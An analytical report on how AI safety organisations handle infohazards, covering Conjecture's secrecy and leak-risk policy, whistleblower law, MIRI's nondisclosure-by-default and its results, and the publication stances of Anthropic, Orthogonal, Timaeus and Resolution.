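Conjecture kept its lists of names short because "trust does not scale". It calculated that if each of a company's 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all of its infohazard secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak.

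The same calculation for smaller groups shows why short lists help.

| Each person's chance of staying silent | All 5 stay silent | All 10 stay silent | All 30 stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if one person's leak doesn't change the chance that anyone else leaks. Colleagues go to the same parties, use the same shared folders and pick up each other's habits, so their leaks probably come in clusters. That makes complete silence more likely than the table shows. In the extreme case, where all 30 either leak or stay silent together, the chance of silence is 95% rather than 21%.

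The percentages are illustrations, not measured leak rates. Conjecture did not say what period they cover, though it noted that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. If the 95% figure is each person's chance of staying silent for a year, five people have a 77% chance of keeping a secret for one year and a 46% chance of keeping it for three.

### What siloing changes

If the 30 employees work in six teams of five, each team knows only its own secret, and each person is 95% reliable, then each secret has a 77% chance of being kept. The chance that all six are kept is still 21%, because all 30 people have to stay silent.

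Siloing reduces how much information leaks. If anyone who leaks reveals everything they know, and all 30 people know all six secrets, there is a 79% chance that all six leak, for an average loss of 4.7 secrets. If each person knows only one secret, the average loss is about 1.4.

Conjecture's real teams would overlap because Leahy, as infohazard coordinator, is on every list. He could accidentally reveal any of the six secrets, so siloing protects the company much less against his mistakes than against an engineer's.

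### The daily rules

The default rule was "need to know". Before mentioning the idle-example trick, a team member was supposed to ask whether the listener needed to hear about it, and to say nothing about it if they didn't.

Conjecture's policy also called for staff to share secret and private information by speaking rather than writing, where possible. Conjecture acknowledged that writing is more useful, since many people can easily absorb one document. But writing leaves traces, often automatically and without the writer knowing. If the flattery researchers had discussed the idle examples in person, eleven people would not have been able to read about them in a chat thread. Without a written record, though, the team may remember its measurements differently six months later, and a new member has less to read.

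Less obviously, a shared document can expose text that was deleted from it. Suppose a researcher writes up the flattery study in Google Docs, deletes a paragraph about idle examples, and gives someone at Redwood Research permission to edit. That person can find the deleted paragraph in the version history. Conjecture told staff to share documents with other organisations only rarely, in a view-only form that hides the history, and with specific people rather than anyone with the link.

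Conjecture called for extra care around some listeners, even when discussing harmless projects. Its examples were engineers who work on capabilities, executives, public figures, influencers, and people who had spread infohazards before or did not take them seriously.

It also warned staff against bragging, especially to romantic interests. An employee may trust a partner completely, but everyone else on the project would have to trust that partner too, and the employee would have to trust every colleague's partner. If all five people on the idle-example project told a partner, ten people would know. If each person had a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody leaked it would fall from 77% to 60%.

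### Talking to outsiders

Conjecture expected some accidental leaks because few people have practice keeping much of their working life private. Several of its example scenarios involve conversations outside the company.

In one example, a researcher from another alignment organisation asks an employee at a conference what people at Conjecture are working on. The employee can describe the public projects, plus any private ones that the researcher's group is allowed to know about. They may also say that Conjecture has private and secret projects it doesn't discuss, even if they aren't on any of them. This is sensible, because if only people with secrets said it, the remark would identify them.

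An employee may realise just after a conversation that they have revealed something potentially infohazardous. Conjecture advised telling the project lead and the coordinator first, and deciding with them what to do, including whether to ask the listeners to keep it quiet, because such situations vary too much for a general rule. For example, if a flattery researcher mentioned idle examples in passing, the listeners may have forgotten them already, and a request for secrecy would reveal that the remark was valuable. If one of the listeners plans to test the idea next week, asking may be worth that risk.

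An employee may also hear a stranger talking publicly about an idea very similar to a secret project. Conjecture wrote that whether to warn the stranger "depends on how good you are with words", and that anyone with doubts should consult the lead and the coordinator first. Even a careful warning has a drawback, since it shows the stranger that Conjecture takes the idea seriously.

All this advice is for well-meaning people who might leak something by accident. Conjecture said it had designed its policy to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and not to resist spies, for which it planned separate security policies. An employee secretly working for a rival would ignore the rules, though short access lists would limit what that person could take. Neither discretion nor short lists would do much against an intruder with an administrator's password, who could open every project folder.

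### Honest about having secrets

Conjecture wanted its staff to be open about keeping secrets, which it called "meta-honesty". They should not volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if someone asked directly, they should say they were following an infohazard policy that hides things, and explain why.

The advice Conjecture kept alongside the policy generally recommended the opposite. Conjecture acknowledged that flatly refusing to discuss an infohazard is sometimes best, but in most cases it wanted staff to talk about other work and give no hint that they were hiding anything.

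Staff can follow both instructions when the question is general. If someone asks whether Conjecture has secrets, an employee can say yes without giving anything away, because the company has published its policy. Specific questions are harder. Suppose someone asks a researcher who studies flattery whether the tracing method showed which training examples matter. Changing the subject may lead the listener to conclude wrongly that there was nothing to report, while refusing to answer may reveal that there was a finding.

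Conjecture did not explain how to handle such a question. Meta-honesty is part of the policy and the advice about avoiding implications is not, so an employee who can't follow both should presumably choose honesty, which would sometimes reveal that a secret exists.

One reader suggested preparing approved statements for staff to rehearse. The team could check beforehand what each statement reveals indirectly, which is hard to do during a conversation. The reader acknowledged that a collection of these statements would be highly sensitive. Rehearsed statements would probably prevent some slips, but the team would still have to decide how far a statement could mislead the listener.

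### The strain on staff

Conjecture recognised that people find it hard not to talk about what they work on all day. Its employees were mostly young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and they spent much of that time talking about projects and ideas. Someone on a secret project would lose part of their social life as well as their colleagues' help.

The company was ambivalent about how to handle the difficulty of keeping secrets. It wrote that staff should embrace the difficulty, that trying to ease it might make things worse, and that by default it should not employ people who have trouble keeping secrets. But it admitted that it could not select people perfectly and that most people can't predict how well they will cope. It thought stress and isolation made leaks more likely, and considered emotional dynamics as real a factor as the number of people who know a secret.

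The risk was higher, Conjecture thought, when someone's main project was secret, when the secrecy lasted a long time, when the project was frightening, or when trusted friends were not in on it. It offered three possible remedies, without promising any of them:

- giving people some work that is not secret;
- putting colleagues who are used to being open with each other on the same secret project;
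- adding a trusted person for emotional support, who would know the project in outline but not how it works.

A support person is one more person who could leak, but adding one could easily be worthwhile. If five people are each 95% likely to keep a secret, the chance that nobody leaks is 77%. A sixth person at 95% lowers it to 74%, but if their support raises the other five to 96%, the chance returns to 77%. The support person also has less to leak, since they don't know the details.

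Two employees, Rachel and Chris, volunteered as confidants for anyone who would rather not approach Leahy, Alfour or Black. This may have mattered because the founders had just written that the company should avoid employing people who find secrecy difficult, which gave anyone struggling with it a reason not to tell them.

Conjecture also wanted people to be able to keep secrets without losing standing with their colleagues. Someone who declines to explain their work can point to the policy. Without written rules, they would have to justify each refusal and might seem unfriendly. Conjecture added that knowing a secret was not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer might have access to things a senior one did not.

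### Penalties for a leak

Conjecture asked current and future employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that repeated the policy. Anyone who intentionally broke the policy, including senior leaders, would face immediate dismissal. The policy also applied to outside collaborators, but Conjecture did not mention NDAs for them and could not dismiss them, so it presumably relied mostly on the threat to their reputation.

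Conjecture promised to be particularly lenient about mistakes for the first few months, and asked staff to report them as quickly as possible so that it could improve the rules. An employee who fears dismissal may hide a leak, and then nobody can limit the damage. However, the company's promise was a little muddled. It said it would not fire anyone "for raising a concern in good faith" unless the sharing was particularly egregious, which is not quite the same as promising not to fire people for honest mistakes.

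The penalty therefore depends on intent, which Leahy alone judges. Suppose an engineer mentions idle examples at a party and calls it a slip, but a colleague thinks the engineer was showing off. Leahy must let everyone who knows the secret see how he reached his verdict, and Conjecture pointed out that his reputation would be at stake. But most of those people work for him. The published rules set no standard of proof and don't let the engineer appeal.

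If Leahy were the suspect, Alfour would decide, and the process would be just as open to the people who knew the secret. Conjecture said it might also bring in outside reviewers because such a decision would be so serious. Alfour was also a founder, so an outside reviewer would have made the process much more credible, but the policy did not require one.

### What an NDA cannot forbid

An employee might also leak on purpose because they think a secret project is dangerous. The published policy makes no exception for this, but British law does. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an agreement between a worker and an employer is void insofar as it would stop the worker from making a "protected disclosure".

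A disclosure counts only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing listed in the Employment Rights Act 1996. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these.

The idle-example trick shows nothing of the kind by itself. An engineer who posts it on a forum or gives it to a rival would not be protected. An engineer who reasonably believes that Conjecture is building something likely to kill people has a better case, because a danger to health or safety doesn't have to be illegal to qualify. American law is often less helpful. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide that argues for stronger protection, points out that whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct and have not caught up with the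 risks of AI.

The British engineer would still have to show that the belief was reasonable. Experts disagree about how dangerous AGI would be and when it might arrive, so an employment tribunal could find the fear too speculative. Siloing makes the belief harder to justify, since an engineer who knows about only one of three secret ways to speed up training can't judge their combined effect.

The engineer must also tell the right person. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added these protections to the 1996 Act, sets out the main options:

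- **The employer.** At Conjecture, this could mean telling Leahy or Alfour.
- **A lawyer,** in the course of getting legal advice.
- **A "prescribed person",** usually a regulator that the government has named for the subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit.
- **Anyone else, including a journalist.** The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have reported the matter already, fear retaliation, or, where there is no prescribed person, expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence. These extra conditions fall away if the failure is exceptionally serious.

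An engineer with a qualifying concern could therefore consult a lawyer without asking the team to add the lawyer to the access document. Going to a regulator would be harder. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, a review of the British system, found no specific prescribed person for the technology sector. The law firm CMS's *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in the United Kingdom* says the law protects reports to the media only in exceptional situations.

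It is unfair dismissal to fire an employee mainly for making a protected disclosure, and compensation is uncapped, according to Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?*. The employer can't get around this by suing for breach of confidence. Sopher + Co's *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy* describes an appeal ruling that treated such a lawsuit as retaliation. But the engineer might lose the job first and have to prove the case afterwards. An outside collaborator might have no protection, because the law covers only people who count as workers.

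### Newer protections for AI workers

The best-known dispute about secrecy agreements at an AI company concerned criticism of the company rather than technical findings. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage his employer, OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he risked nearly $2 million in equity and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

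Conjecture's policy was narrower, since it did not cover information that would merely embarrass the company. An employee could in principle criticise Conjecture's strategy without breaking the policy, as long as the criticism revealed no capability-relevant finding. Conjecture did not publish the wording of the NDAs with the policy, so it is unclear whether they were equally narrow.

Legislators have since begun to write protections specifically for AI workers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers reports of catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch describe the threshold as a foreseeable risk of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers such harm only if it would come about in specified ways, and Ganz and Koch would prefer it to cover the harm however it came about. Late amendments narrowed who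 qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the European Union's AI Act includes whistleblower protections, and the EU launched a secure reporting tool in late 2025. In the United States, a senator introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass such protections.

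Britain has no equivalent, so an engineer there who is worried about a secret AI project still has to rely on the 1996 Act. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten critical gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The committee also noted that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. New limits on NDAs start in January 2027, but the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026) describes them as covering victims of crime and people who experience or witness harassment at work.

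## How does MIRI's nondisclosure by default work, and what came of it?

MIRI adopted nondisclosure by default almost four years before Conjecture published its labels and lists. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that most results found there would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

AI researchers routinely post their papers online for free. MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the move seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

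MIRI had held results back before 2018. Staff checked whether logical induction, one of its best-known results, was dangerous before releasing it, which took almost six months according to one forum commenter. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The 2018 policy changed the default, so that staff needed a reason to publish a result rather than a reason to withhold it.

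The rule mainly affected a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, produces systems that work well but are very hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would let designers see what a system was doing from the start, and was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost. Soares wrote that the team programmed largely in Haskell, but he gave no technical details.

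### Soares's reasons

Soares summarised the case for the rule in five points:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects.
2. Its ideas were still half-formed, so sharing them would not help other people much. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which few scientists could use until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations.
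3. Researchers would make progress faster if they did not have to explain their work and defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. The work might lead to capability gains, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about that.
5. Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

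Only the last two points are about dangerous information. The first three would also apply to a group whose results nobody could misuse. So when MIRI withholds a result, outsiders can't infer that MIRI thinks it is hazardous. At Conjecture, by contrast, a secret label means someone there suspected the information might be hazardous.

Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. The harmless one was interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation returns a single number, which may be slightly wrong because of rounding, while interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound. If the area of a square is between 3.9 and 4.1 square metres, for example, it gives a side length between 1.97 and 2.03 metres. This guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's theory of alignment were like this, Soares wanted to spread it as widely as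 possible, so that people building powerful AI would use it.

Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. This is true even though it can't sort photographs of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares worried that a theory of alignment might likewise open up new ways to build powerful AI. If it did, he thought it much less clear that publishing the theory would do good.

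Soares did not think anyone could reliably tell the two cases apart in advance, because it can take years to see where an insight leads, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. His worry was about ideas with no obvious use yet, which sets it apart from most of Conjecture's worries. The idle-example trick, for instance, has an obvious use today, and a team can measure how much training time it saves.

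Soares's argument depends on how soon AGI arrives. If developers can build it with existing methods in a few years, new theory has little time to influence them, so withholding it achieves less. Soares acknowledged this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was little.

### Thinking behind closed doors

Soares also argued that secrecy helped people come up with ideas. MIRI's researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also advance capabilities, so many shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. He feared that this kept them from exploring many of the directions where the best ideas might be.

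His evidence was his own experience and what researchers told him. MIRI had set up "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that sharing anything outside the group would require a long, irritating process and everyone's active support. People reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

The reports are plausible, but they are weak evidence for a permanent rule covering most of an organisation's work. Soares gave no numbers and did not compare closed retreats with open ones. Retreats may help for reasons other than secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats often produced unusually good conversations, and attributed much of the retreats' energy to their novelty and limited length. Staff who had moved to quieter places during the pandemic also found large benefits in living near other researchers, which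 does not require secrecy either.

### A default without a procedure

Soares published a default and the reasoning behind it. Conjecture later wrote rules for much that he left open.

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Most results, hazardous or not | Information that could advance AGI |
| Who inside may know | Not stated | Named people or named groups |
| Who approves release | Not stated | Project members, the coordinator and outside reviewers, depending on the level |
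| Usual ground for release | A specific safety benefit | Not stated |
| Penalty for a deliberate breach | Not stated | Dismissal |

If the flattery team had worked at MIRI, both its study of flattery and its trick for skipping idle examples would have stayed internal by default. To publish the study, someone would have had to explain how it would improve safety. The team could have kept the trick internal without first deciding whether it was dangerous, and the announced rule would not have stopped them from discussing it with colleagues. Under Conjecture's policy, the flattery study could have been public from the start, but a colleague would have had to be added to a list before hearing about the trick.

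MIRI's approach avoids some of the difficult classification decisions that Conjecture's staff faced, but it also withholds much more work that is harmless and gives outsiders almost nothing to check. The rule only described what would happen to "most" results, so nobody could say whether MIRI had broken it.

### Hubinger's exception

Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, announced that his own research would remain public by default. He had discussed this with MIRI, and they had agreed that his work was a reasonable exception to its nondisclosure default. Hubinger thought that safety researchers needed to share their work with each other and with the wider machine-learning community. He would still review results for possible harm and try to publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk.

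Soares replied that he did not see the policy as an obstacle. He said that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, and that this did not require much bureaucracy. He wanted the rule to protect researchers from pressure to publish before they were ready, not to override their considered judgement.

This fills one of the gaps in the 2018 announcement by suggesting that the researchers themselves decide. It also works much like Conjecture's unanimity requirement, because one uneasy colleague is enough to keep the work internal. But Soares warned in the same comment that incentives in machine learning favour publishing, so people often conclude that something is obviously safe when the evidence doesn't support it. His exception relies on the same kind of judgement, though he may have trusted MIRI's staff to be more careful than most.

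The policy barely affected other people connected with MIRI. One outside researcher funded by MIRI wrote that it had no direct effect on them. This researcher made most of their work public and avoided lines of research that seemed likely to increase risk.

### The costs he expected

Soares listed five costs:

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
2. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
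3. It would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote collaborators and other outsiders.
4. It would find it harder to raise money, because donors could see less of its work.
5. Keeping research private would bring social and logistical costs.

He planned to work hard to offset part of the first drawback and was not very worried about the second. He expected that MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other three. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the rule years earlier. By 2018 they seemed bearable, because a shortage of money was holding MIRI back less than before, though still somewhat, and MIRI saw outreach as a job that others could do.

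MIRI's hiring effort seems to have worked. At the end of 2017, it planned to add about ten researchers in two years. Two years later it had added eight, with a ninth about to start, according to MIRI (2019). It found most candidates through four-and-a-half-day workshops, where it could get to know people without showing them its unpublished work.

Feedback was harder to replace. In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on some of MIRI's undisclosed research, said it was a shame to have less access to the ideas of Paul Christiano, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's earlier work. Shlegeris was much less concerned about losing critics who would never have engaged deeply. He admitted that engaging less with critics in general probably made MIRI more likely to be on completely the wrong track, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

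The social drawbacks are harder to measure. A member of the LessWrong team once advised a friend looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly, and gave MIRI as an example. The adviser wrote that people who hold secrets may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders because they might let something slip, and that they can't explain the true reasons for their beliefs. The adviser still thought some people should take such jobs.

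### Donors who could not see the work

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in about $601,000, short of its $1 million target. It had raised $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) said the nondisclosure rule made it difficult for some donors to give, either because they disagreed with the rule or because they felt they lacked the evidence to compare MIRI with other charities. Several donors had told MIRI this directly.

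MIRI listed the rule as one of eight possible causes and did not know how much each had mattered. Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, and tax rules had changed. A few large gifts often decided how well a campaign went, and no donation during this month-long campaign exceeded $100,000. The donors' complaints show that secrecy cost MIRI some money, but the figures don't show how much.

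In December 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors each year described the dilemma that secret research creates for them. Refusing to fund it encourages organisations to reveal dangerous findings to get money, but funding it on trust may mean paying people who have found nothing, or who enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. The reviewer suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

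In reply to a later edition of the review, a MIRI supporter said that few outsiders had checked the work closely even when it was public. The supporter had never relied on such checks, and trusted MIRI based on how clearly its leaders thought about the overall problem. This may be a good reason for someone who knows those leaders' thinking well, but it doesn't help a newcomer. Another reader recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given MIRI a substantial grant because it liked the logical induction paper, and the supporter agreed.

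Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after the rule took effect, providing $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. An organisation with such a funder can afford to lose some smaller donors. A new safety group would find it much harder to copy the rule, because it would have neither the funder nor an earlier public result to point to.

### Secrets between colleagues

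Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described an earlier period of secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that MIRI became very secretive about its research as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects she learned almost nothing about.

Taylor and others were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. This siloing gave the executive much the same role as Conjecture's coordinator. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the question would make AI arrive sooner.

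Taylor's account doesn't fit well with Soares's fifth reason, which depends on colleagues being able to share an idea first and worry about it later. Both may be accurate, since secrecy can let a small group talk freely while excluding everyone else, including other employees. Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so her account can't show how the rule worked afterwards. Her post is mainly about mental health in the community around MIRI, and commenters disagreed strongly about the causes of the problems she described. Her description of the secrecy is one former employee's recollection, but it is more specific about daily practice than anything in Soares's announcement.

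### What happened to the secret research

In November 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. A year later he reported that progress had been steady but slower than expected. He said he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but still expected some reasonably soon.

By December 2020 he had changed his mind. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

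In 2018 Soares predicted that the rule would speed up research significantly overall, but in 2020 he gave slow progress as part of the reason for losing hope. He did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. The slow progress is some evidence against his prediction, but the work might have gone even more slowly in public. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published.

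MIRI did not release the withheld results when it stopped making the programme its main effort. It explained a little more clearly what it had been attempting, but other researchers could not learn which approaches had failed or why. MIRI also kept most of its other research undisclosed by default. The exceptions included Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's new mathematical description of agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis being considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

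One withheld result was meant to be published. In 2018, Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an AI system could justifiably trust a successor it builds, and that a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually". A MIRI supporter noted about a year later that it had not appeared, and it was not among the public work MIRI highlighted at the end of 2020.

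Nondisclosure by default can easily outlast the research it was meant to protect. To publish an old result, someone has to write it up and explain what good releasing it would do, and few people want to do that for a project that did not work. MIRI may also have had a good reason to wait, since an idea that fails as a foundation for safe AI could still be useful for building unsafe AI, and some staff still hoped to revive the research.

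### Where the rule stands now

In 2023, MIRI turned to trying to persuade governments and the public to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in early 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, because MIRI no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. A member of its communications team later wrote in *What is MIRI currently doing* that making this shift was a large part of why MIRI had looked quieter in 2024.

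MIRI also dropped its agent foundations team, which studied the basic theory of how agents reason and act. A reader commenting on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024) at first thought this was a very bad move. After talking to the team, the reader decided the team would be better off in its own organisation, with its own funding, than in one that had little hope for its work.

These changes left the nondisclosure rule with much less to cover, since policy memos and books for the public only work if people read them. But the rule did not disappear. In a 2024 discussion, a member of the communications team said MIRI had explained its research poorly, partly because "we were/are" keeping it secret on purpose. In a later reply to a potential donor, another employee wrote that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years ago for fear of speeding up progress towards superhuman AI. The employee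 added that the main reason MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending was not secrecy but wanting the freedom to try unusual projects without having to justify each one.

By Soares's argument, MIRI now has less reason to keep the old results internal. He had said the danger of foundational ideas mattered less if AGI was close. Most of MIRI's researchers gave AGI forecasts in a poll in the autumn of 2023, and the median was nine years. That leaves some time for a new theory to influence capabilities, but less than the decades that probability theory had.

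MIRI does not appear to have announced an end to nondisclosure by default or a general release of the research it withheld. Its list of 2026 updates includes a memo on China's statements about AI governance and a new channel for AI news and analysis.

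## What have other safety startups and nonprofits put in writing?

Four months after Conjecture published its infohazard policy, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that many people and organisations had expressed support for it but none had publicly committed to anything similar. Conjecture knew of one organisation that had adopted such a policy privately, but did not name it.

Since then Anthropic, Orthogonal, Timaeus, Apollo Research and Resolution have made public statements about how they decide what to publish. Most are only a few sentences long. They show whether an organisation leans towards publishing or withholding, but usually not who decides, how many people must agree or what happens after a leak. METR has described its rules in much more detail, but those rules mainly protect information that AI companies entrust to it.

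### Anthropic's unpublished review procedure

Anthropic began in 2021 as a safety startup, but it also trains and sells large models, so it probably has many more capability-relevant findings than Conjecture did. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research. A reader took this to mean that it published the rest, and asked whether dividing research this way was too simple.

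The reader gave two examples. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counted this as safety research, though it also makes models more commercially valuable. The second was Hyena, a Stanford group's alternative to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Hyena was meant to rival the transformer while handling much longer texts and taking less computation to train. The group cited several results from interpretability, the study of how models function, as motivation and wrote that progress in that field had made the work possible. Unlike the invented flattery study, this is a real case of capabilities researchers using interpretability work, though it doesn't show how long the group would have needed without those results.

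An Anthropic researcher replied that the company did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighed the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Difficult cases went through a formal infohazard review. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe.

Anthropic could therefore publish the flattery team's tracing method if its benefit to safety outweighed the harm of exposing idle examples. Conjecture's rules list who must approve a release but don't require them to weigh its safety benefit against its harm.

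Anthropic had a good reason not to publish a list of sensitive topics, since the list would show rivals where to look. That reason doesn't apply to the review procedure. Conjecture disclosed who reviews a finding and who can block its release, and revealed no findings in doing so.

### Would publishing the document help?

A later exchange, about Anthropic's separate policy on how staff can report non-compliance, dealt with how much outsiders can learn from an internal policy. A commenter wanted more detail, because a company could publish a description like Anthropic's while having a weak or fake system. An Anthropic employee replied that the document would matter much less than whether the company upheld the policy and staff treated it as a real option, and said that both were true. Preparing internal documents for release also takes time, and someone may seize on a misreading.

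The commenter thought details mattered more for some other policies. He expected Anthropic's infohazard review to be good but was not confident, and wanted to see a redacted version of the text. He mostly withdrew his suggestion that secret policies are probably bad, because companies get too little credit for publishing good policies and readers can misinterpret them. Another participant doubted that the harm would go much beyond a few people saying unkind things.

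Outsiders can't recognise a breach of rules they haven't seen, though the employee was right that a document can't prove anyone follows it. If Anthropic published a paper that turned out to speed up training, nobody outside the company could tell whether the reviewers had misjudged the paper or had never seen it.

The commenter also suggested that an external auditor read the policy and publish an opinion of it. This would avoid most of the drawbacks the employee described. The auditor would need to see some past decisions as well as the policy, or the employee's objection would apply to the audit too.

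### Orthogonal and Conjecture's precedent

Orthogonal, the small European nonprofit that Tamsin Leake launched in 2023, came closest to publicly adopting Conjecture's policy. It called the policy "a sensible precedent" for internal sharing and said it intended to be very careful about findings that could advance capabilities. It did not say that Conjecture's rules bound its own staff, or which of those rules it would use.

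Orthogonal considered unlisted posts a reasonable default for sharing work outside the organisation. An unlisted post doesn't appear in a site's index, but anyone with the link can usually read it. On a fundraising page with almost the same text, Leake wrote "locked posts" instead, which presumably only approved readers can open.

Unlisted and locked posts give quite different protection. Suppose the flattery team describes the idle-example trick in an unlisted post and sends the link to four people. Any of them can forward it, and the team won't know who has read it. Conjecture told its staff to share documents with specific people rather than with anyone who had the link, so locked posts are much closer to what it did.

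### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus, a nonprofit launched in October 2023, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its work is fairly close to the invented flattery study. *Announcing Timaeus* acknowledged that progress in this field could speed up capabilities in the medium term. Timaeus was asking other alignment researchers for advice, and promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way.

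A reader thought that publishing by default would be risky for an interpretability group like Timaeus, because interpretability might help people build dangerously powerful systems long before anyone understood them well enough to direct a superintelligence. Someone from Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that it judged its current projects to pose no significant risk of advancing capabilities. This policy is weaker than MIRI's nondisclosure by default, because Timaeus described no presumption for or against publishing.

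Some of the same people later chose openness. In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute to start a nonprofit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) described it as a response to the view that alignment is not on track. According to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, they soon renamed it Resolution because a startup in another field was already using the name Sequent.

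In its launch post, *Sequent*, Resolution promises to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". Dual-use research can serve both good and harmful purposes. The founders wanted openness because it makes working with other organisations more fruitful. They also thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years, in which case separate organisations that exchanged ideas only every six months would get very few rounds before then. They used this to argue for putting many researchers in one organisation, but it also favours fast publication.

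Resolution hopes to improve the theory of how networks learn, which is the kind of work that worried Nate Soares at MIRI. Soares also conceded that withholding theory achieves less if AGI is close, so Resolution's default partly fits his reasoning. But Resolution wants its ideas to change how leading companies train models within the next few years. If a theory can reach those companies that quickly for safety purposes, so can a finding relevant to capabilities, which makes the dual-use review important. The founders did not say who would do the review or what would fail it.

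Resolution also plans to be much larger than most alignment nonprofits, with 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the guaranteed part of its first grant at $108 million, with the rest dependent on hiring and computing needs. If 80 people knew the idle-example trick and each had a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that nobody leaked it would be below 2% by Conjecture's method. Siloing would improve those odds, but the founders set up a single organisation so that people in different areas would hear each other's ideas.

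### Apollo Research starts with secrecy

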